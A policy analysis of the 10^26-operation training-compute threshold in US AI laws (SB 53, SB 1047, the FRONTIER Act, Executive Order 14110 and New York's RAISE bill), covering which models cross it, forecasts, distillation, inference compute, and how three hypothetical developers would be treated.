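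Other comparisons depend on wording that the outline leaves open. California requires a safety framework from the company in the second row of the earlier table, while the FRONTIER Act would put that company in its lowest tier. But California's penalties are much lower, and it requires no audits. If courts compared the laws duty by duty, California could keep its wider coverage and lose its weaker provisions. If they compared each law as a whole, SB 53 might be preempted entirely. The revised bill would also have to specify who decides which law applies, since a developer would need to know before a dispute reached court.

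A floor would remove much of the benefit of a federal law for industry, because developers could rely on a set of minimum duties but would still have to watch 50 state legislatures for stricter ones. In July, Trahan's office had quoted nine organisations praising the original bill. The technology trade group CCIA, which had campaigned for a single national standard, was not among them.

It is unclear whether Obernolte supports the change. In September he told a broadband conference that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that the separate bills might be combined for a House vote in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow". No hearing or vote appears to have taken place by early December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

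Democrats won both houses in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries of New York is due to become speaker in January. The new majority makes a federal floor more likely than the preemption in the original section 9, because the strongest opposition to preemption came from unions, advocacy groups and Democrats.

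Democrats cannot pass such a law alone. They would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. They would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes). In March Trump's administration asked Congress to replace state AI laws with a national standard, and a bill that leaves the stricter state laws in force would meet only part of that request.

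## Which models and developers the 10^26 threshold catches, and which it misses

Published estimates put at least three models, all from 2025, above 10^26 operations. Outsiders do not seem to have estimated totals for the leading closed models of 2026. Among models whose totals are known or can be estimated, many of the best from the past few years were below the threshold, some far below it.

### Models with estimates above the threshold

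A list of very large models from Epoch AI, which ends in about mid-2025, contains 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Only two have estimates above 10^26. Epoch puts xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26, and considers this fairly precise because it could work from the training time, the hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch inferred a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 from the likely size of an earlier, smaller Anthropic model, so Opus 4 may be on either side of the threshold. A third model, xAI's Grok 4, is above the threshold at about 5 × 10^26, and in September 2026 Epoch still listed it as the largest known training run.

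To compile the list, Epoch searched recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top of several benchmark rankings, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. Many developers had published neither the size of their model nor the hardware used to train it. For these models, Epoch estimated training compute from benchmark scores, using a curve for each benchmark fitted to models whose compute it knew. When tested on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with exactly 10^26 operations could therefore easily be listed at 4.5 × 10^25 or 2.2 × 10^26.

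The method also underestimates the compute of any large model that performs worse than its size would suggest. This probably happened with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the list puts at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. Epoch AI's later article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a rough figure of $200 million for the model's pre-training. Grok 4 cost around $500 million for 5 × 10^26 operations. At the same cost per operation, GPT-4.5 would have used 2 × 10^26, twice the threshold.

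### Forecasts of the number

Two forecasts from spring 2025 projected rapid growth in the number of models above 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the compute available to the whole AI industry, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divided that share among models of different sizes according to past patterns. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from the largest training run instead, and projected its size from investment, chip prices and the length of the run.

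| By the end of | Kumar and Manning: median (90% interval) | Epoch AI: median |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | No figure given |
| 2029 | Not forecast | Over 200 |

Epoch's forecast for the end of 2026 ranges from 10 to 80 models, depending on how much companies invest and how many of them train models near the largest size. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% interval. This is weaker evidence for the forecast than they claim when they call it considerable, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years.

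Three models by the end of 2025 would be at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range, and one of the three is doubtful. The forecast could still be right, because companies may have trained other models above the threshold without publishing enough information to estimate their compute. There is too little public data to judge the forecasts for 2026.

Part of the shortfall may be real, though. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest training run had grown at that rate since Grok 3, it would have reached about 6 × 10^27 operations by September 2026, twelve times the estimate for Grok 4. Either companies have done much larger runs that nobody outside them can measure, or the leading developers have used their compute for other things.

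The forecasts also count models differently from the laws. Epoch counts each large pre-training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it count as one model. California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for every substantially modified version of a frontier model, which would raise a count based on the law. Excluding models that a company trains and offers only in China would lower that count.

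Kumar and Manning suggest instead covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far, which would keep the number of new models covered each year steady. Their median forecast is that this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25 in September 2026, half the figure in the state laws. But developers could apply it only if they knew the size of the largest run, and the companies most likely to have trained that model keep the figure secret.

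### The closed models of 2026

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index of general capability in September 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for any of these models. Their developers do not publish the figures needed to calculate it, and Epoch does not estimate training compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models use extra compute for each answer, so a high score no longer indicates how much compute went into training.

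The available hardware suggests that these companies could cross the threshold easily. Epoch gives the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, a capacity equal to 1.5 million H100 chips. At the speed per chip that Meta achieved with Llama:

1.5 million × 4 × 10^14 operations per second = 6 × 10^20 operations per second

At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 46 hours. Meta's cluster in 2024 would have needed around half a year. A company with a fraction of this hardware could train a model above the threshold in a few weeks, so at least one of the leading models of 2026 very likely exceeded it. But a company that has the chips may not use them for one large run, as was the case with GPT-5 in 2025.

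Whether SB 53 covers a closed model depends on the developer's own count of its training compute. For a model near 10^26, leaving out one disputed stage of training could bring the count below the threshold, and no outsider would notice. The transparency reports that SB 53 requires do not have to state training compute, so readers cannot check the figure even when the developer accepts that the law applies.

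### How well compute identified the best models

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch concludes that it very likely used less training compute, which had not happened before in the GPT series. If each generation had continued to use about a hundred times as much as the last, pre-training GPT-5 would have taken 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

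Epoch attributes the drop to a change in how developers improve models. Until about September 2024, most language models used a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New techniques for teaching models to reason then made post-training much more productive, so a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on post-training stays at $2 million. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors, and experiments on a smaller model are faster.

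If GPT-4.5 used 2 × 10^26 operations and GPT-5 used less than half as much, then GPT-4.5 was above the threshold and GPT-5, the better model, was below it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether these figures are correct. Under SB 53, a large developer in that position would need to include GPT-4.5 in its safety framework but not GPT-5, because the framework applies only to frontier models.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and notes that most state-of-the-art models released in the next two and a half years used less than three times that amount, or 6.3 × 10^25. On these estimates, most of the best models released between March 2023 and September 2025 were below the 10^26 threshold, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3.

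DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, was further below. It uses 37 billion active parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of the threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta spent on Llama 3.1. For a model with 49 billion active parameters to reach the threshold through pre-training alone, its developer would need:

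10^26 ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 340 trillion tokens

A model that takes about 9 × 10^24 operations to pre-train on 30 trillion tokens would need about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 through pre-training alone. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama, about a twentieth of that. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, which could make up some of the difference. But after pre-training on 30 trillion tokens, the developer could use ten times as much compute again on reinforcement learning without reaching 10^26.

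Open-weight models such as these trail closed ones by only a short time. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. GLM-5.3's training compute is not public. If it is below 10^26 operations, as DeepSeek-V3's was, then a model that a law with that threshold doesn't cover can match the hacking ability of covered models little more than half a year later, and anyone can download it for free. American laws would be hard to apply to a Chinese developer whatever the threshold, but an American company could train such a model too.

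Compute and capability are still related. The compute used for the leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and Epoch still attributes most of the progress in AI to scale. Epoch can also estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores to within a factor of 2.2, which would be impossible if the two were independent. However, it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, which makes the connection look tighter than it is across all models. The largest miss in its published test was DeepSeek-V2, which it estimated at 4.6 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 10^24. Compute separates models well when their totals differ a thousandfold, but when they differ by a factor of five or ten, a model built with better methods can outperform one that used more compute. Many of the leading models of 2025 were within that distance of the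 threshold.

Epoch also expected GPT-5 to be an exception. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, after which a developer could expand it only by expanding the whole run. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out a year later, but the prediction can't be checked without a public estimate of its training compute.

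### Why smaller models can match larger ones

Better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year, according to published estimates that Epoch AI cites. At the slower rate, a developer in October 2026 would need about 1.7 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 operations by the methods of October 2023, when President Biden signed the order. At the faster rate, it would need about 6.7 × 10^23, less than a hundredth of the threshold. These figures are extrapolated from very uncertain estimates, but even at the slower rate the new model would fall far below the threshold in the American laws.

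The same progress makes models above the threshold more capable, so the strongest models will still tend to be above it as long as the leading developers keep increasing the compute in their training runs. The threshold is therefore more useful for tracking the strongest models than for covering every model with capabilities that were dangerous when legislators chose it.

Developers that follow the leaders also save on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only around a tenth of it going to the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments to find out what works. A competitor that learns what works can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. Training compute measures only the final run, not the experiments before it.

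Distillation passes on part of a large model's ability more directly. If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, uses it to write training data, and trains a second model on that data with 5 × 10^24 operations, the second model's own total is a twentieth of the threshold. Epoch asks whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total. Counting it would put the second model well above 10^26, but it would also put a student's project trained on a few thousand chatbot answers above the threshold. *Beyond Training* lists other ways researchers have identified to stay below a threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models, or enlarging a small trained model and continuing to train it.

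#### Computing spent at use

A developer or user can also improve a trained model's results by using more compute on each task, for example by letting it reason for longer or by keeping the best of many attempts. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this "threatens to break" the approach of regulating by training compute, because a model below the threshold could then perform as well as models above it.

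The compute involved is tiny compared with training. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If someone has the model with 49 billion active parameters attempt a hacking task a thousand times, using a million tokens each time, the total is about 10^20 operations. That is a millionth of the threshold, and none of it counts as training.

Ord also notes that performance usually stops improving after a certain amount of extra computing, and that getting past this plateau takes a good deal of research. A model at GPT-4's level given 100,000 times its normal computing might be unable to use most of it. Newer models have done better. Ord reproduces a chart from the ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, showing that scores continued to rise over a 10,000-fold increase in computing. Extra computing also helps models above the threshold, so it does not remove their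 advantage, but it makes training compute an increasingly weak indicator of what a particular system can do.

Adding the computing used to run a model to the legal total would not solve the problem, because the same model could then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and its developer could not know in advance. Ord suggests that laws might instead cover all systems above 10^26 operations of pre-training and also systems above some smaller figure. This makes sense only if the second group is limited to systems that use a lot of computing per task. No existing law does this. *Beyond Training* compared the threshold rules in force or proposed and found that none attaches a duty to the computing used to run models. That computing is growing quickly, and Epoch's November 2026 figures show the world's capacity to run AI agents increasing 4.6-fold in a year.

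### Hooker's critique and the case for a rough filter

Sara Hooker, formerly of Cohere, drew the strongest conclusion from these trends in 2024, before most of this evidence existed. She argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Her description of the relationship has held up well. For example, it changed rapidly with GPT-5, when a single advance in post-training was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

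Defenders of compute thresholds argue that a filter only needs to be easy to apply and roughly right, because closer examination follows. Their case that the thresholds are easy to apply is convincing. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided" because they see compute and capability thresholds as complementary.

Whether 10^26 is roughly right is more doubtful, and depends on whether the threshold is meant to identify models or companies. It missed most state-of-the-art models up to September 2025. It did better at identifying the leading American developers, since xAI had clearly passed 10^26 by then, and Anthropic and OpenAI may have done so with Opus 4 and GPT-4.5. But this helps only if a law also covers a company's other models once one of them passes the threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 worked that way, whereas the enacted version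 limits its main duties to the models above 10^26.

A threshold of 10^25, the European Union's figure, would have covered nearly all the leading models of 2023 to 2025, along with some that were well behind the frontier by the end of that period. It would still have missed DeepSeek-V3.

Heim and Koessler see more promise in effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in method. This would answer Hooker's objection that the relationship changes, but the size of the adjustment is as uncertain as the rate of progress. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations two years after the reference date would have an effective compute of 1.6 × 10^26 at the slower rate and 1.4 × 10^27 at the faster one. A legislature would have to set the rate in law or let an agency choose it, and that choice would affect the result more than anything the developer measured.

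### Three invented developers under four texts

The examples below show how the laws differ, assuming that all three developers are American, that their models are for general use, and that computing costs $2 per chip-hour at the speed Meta achieved.

- A large laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $417 million. It has $20 billion in yearly revenue and has spent $15 billion on AI development over three years.
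- A distiller trains a new model from scratch with 4 × 10^24 operations, for about $5.6 million, on data written by another company's frontier model.
- A start-up with $30 million in yearly revenue takes an open-weight model that its publisher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and trains it further with 4 × 10^25 operations of its own, for about $56 million.

| | Laboratory | Distiller | Start-up |
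|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Reports to the government | No duty | Unclear; reports at most |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | All duties | No duty | All duties |
| SB 53 (2025) | Heavier tier | No duty | Probably no duty |
| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | Top tier | No regular duty | Probably lowest tier |

All four texts cover the laboratory, but their requirements differ. The order required only reports, SB 1047 would have forbidden a release that posed an unreasonable risk, and SB 53 requires a published safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would add a requirement for a licensed verifier, because the laboratory exceeds both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

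The start-up's finished model took 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train, but the start-up performed only a sixth of them. The order applied to "any model" above 10^26 and did not explain who had to report a model that two companies had trained in turn. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would probably have exempted the start-up, because the proposal covered companies conducting a training run above 10^26 and the start-up's own run was much smaller.

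SB 1047 would have treated the start-up the same as the laboratory. The start-up's fine-tuning exceeded both 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, so it would have become the developer of a new covered model, required to have a safety protocol, run tests and undergo yearly audits. The bill had no revenue test that could have exempted the start-up. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute. Even if only the start-up's own training counted, that is $5.6 million, nearly a fifth of its yearly revenue. Under the bill's text of 5 June 2024, however, responsibility would have stayed with the original publisher, because the limit then was 25% of the original compute and the start-up added only 20%.

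Under SB 53, the start-up probably has no obligations, because its own compute use is below 10^26 operations. If a court also counted the compute the publisher used for training, the start-up would fall in the law's lower tier.

The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act makes it harder for the start-up to avoid coverage by relying on its own small share of the computing. The summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or started to. The start-up would therefore probably be in the lowest tier, where a late report could cost it up to $1 million a day. It could reach the next tier only by spending at least $1 billion on AI over three years. On the same reading, even a company that fine-tuned the same open-weight model for $5,000 would have trained a frontier model, and nothing in the definitions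 clearly exempts it.

The distiller has no regular duty under any of the four texts, however capable its model is, because its own training used only 4% of the threshold amount. SB 1047 as introduced in February 2024 also covered models that a developer could expect to perform like one trained that year with 10^26 operations. A good distilled model might have qualified, but legislators later removed the performance test. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against the model that supplied the training data would extend to the distiller's model if the latter had learned largely from that data.

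New York's RAISE bill came closest to covering this case. The distiller's model would probably have counted as a frontier model under both the early State Senate print and the version passed in June 2025. The passed version set a $5 million minimum, just below the model's compute cost of $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. At $1.75 per chip-hour, the cost would have fallen below the minimum. The bill would still have imposed no obligations on the distiller, because it had not spent $100 million on computing for frontier models.
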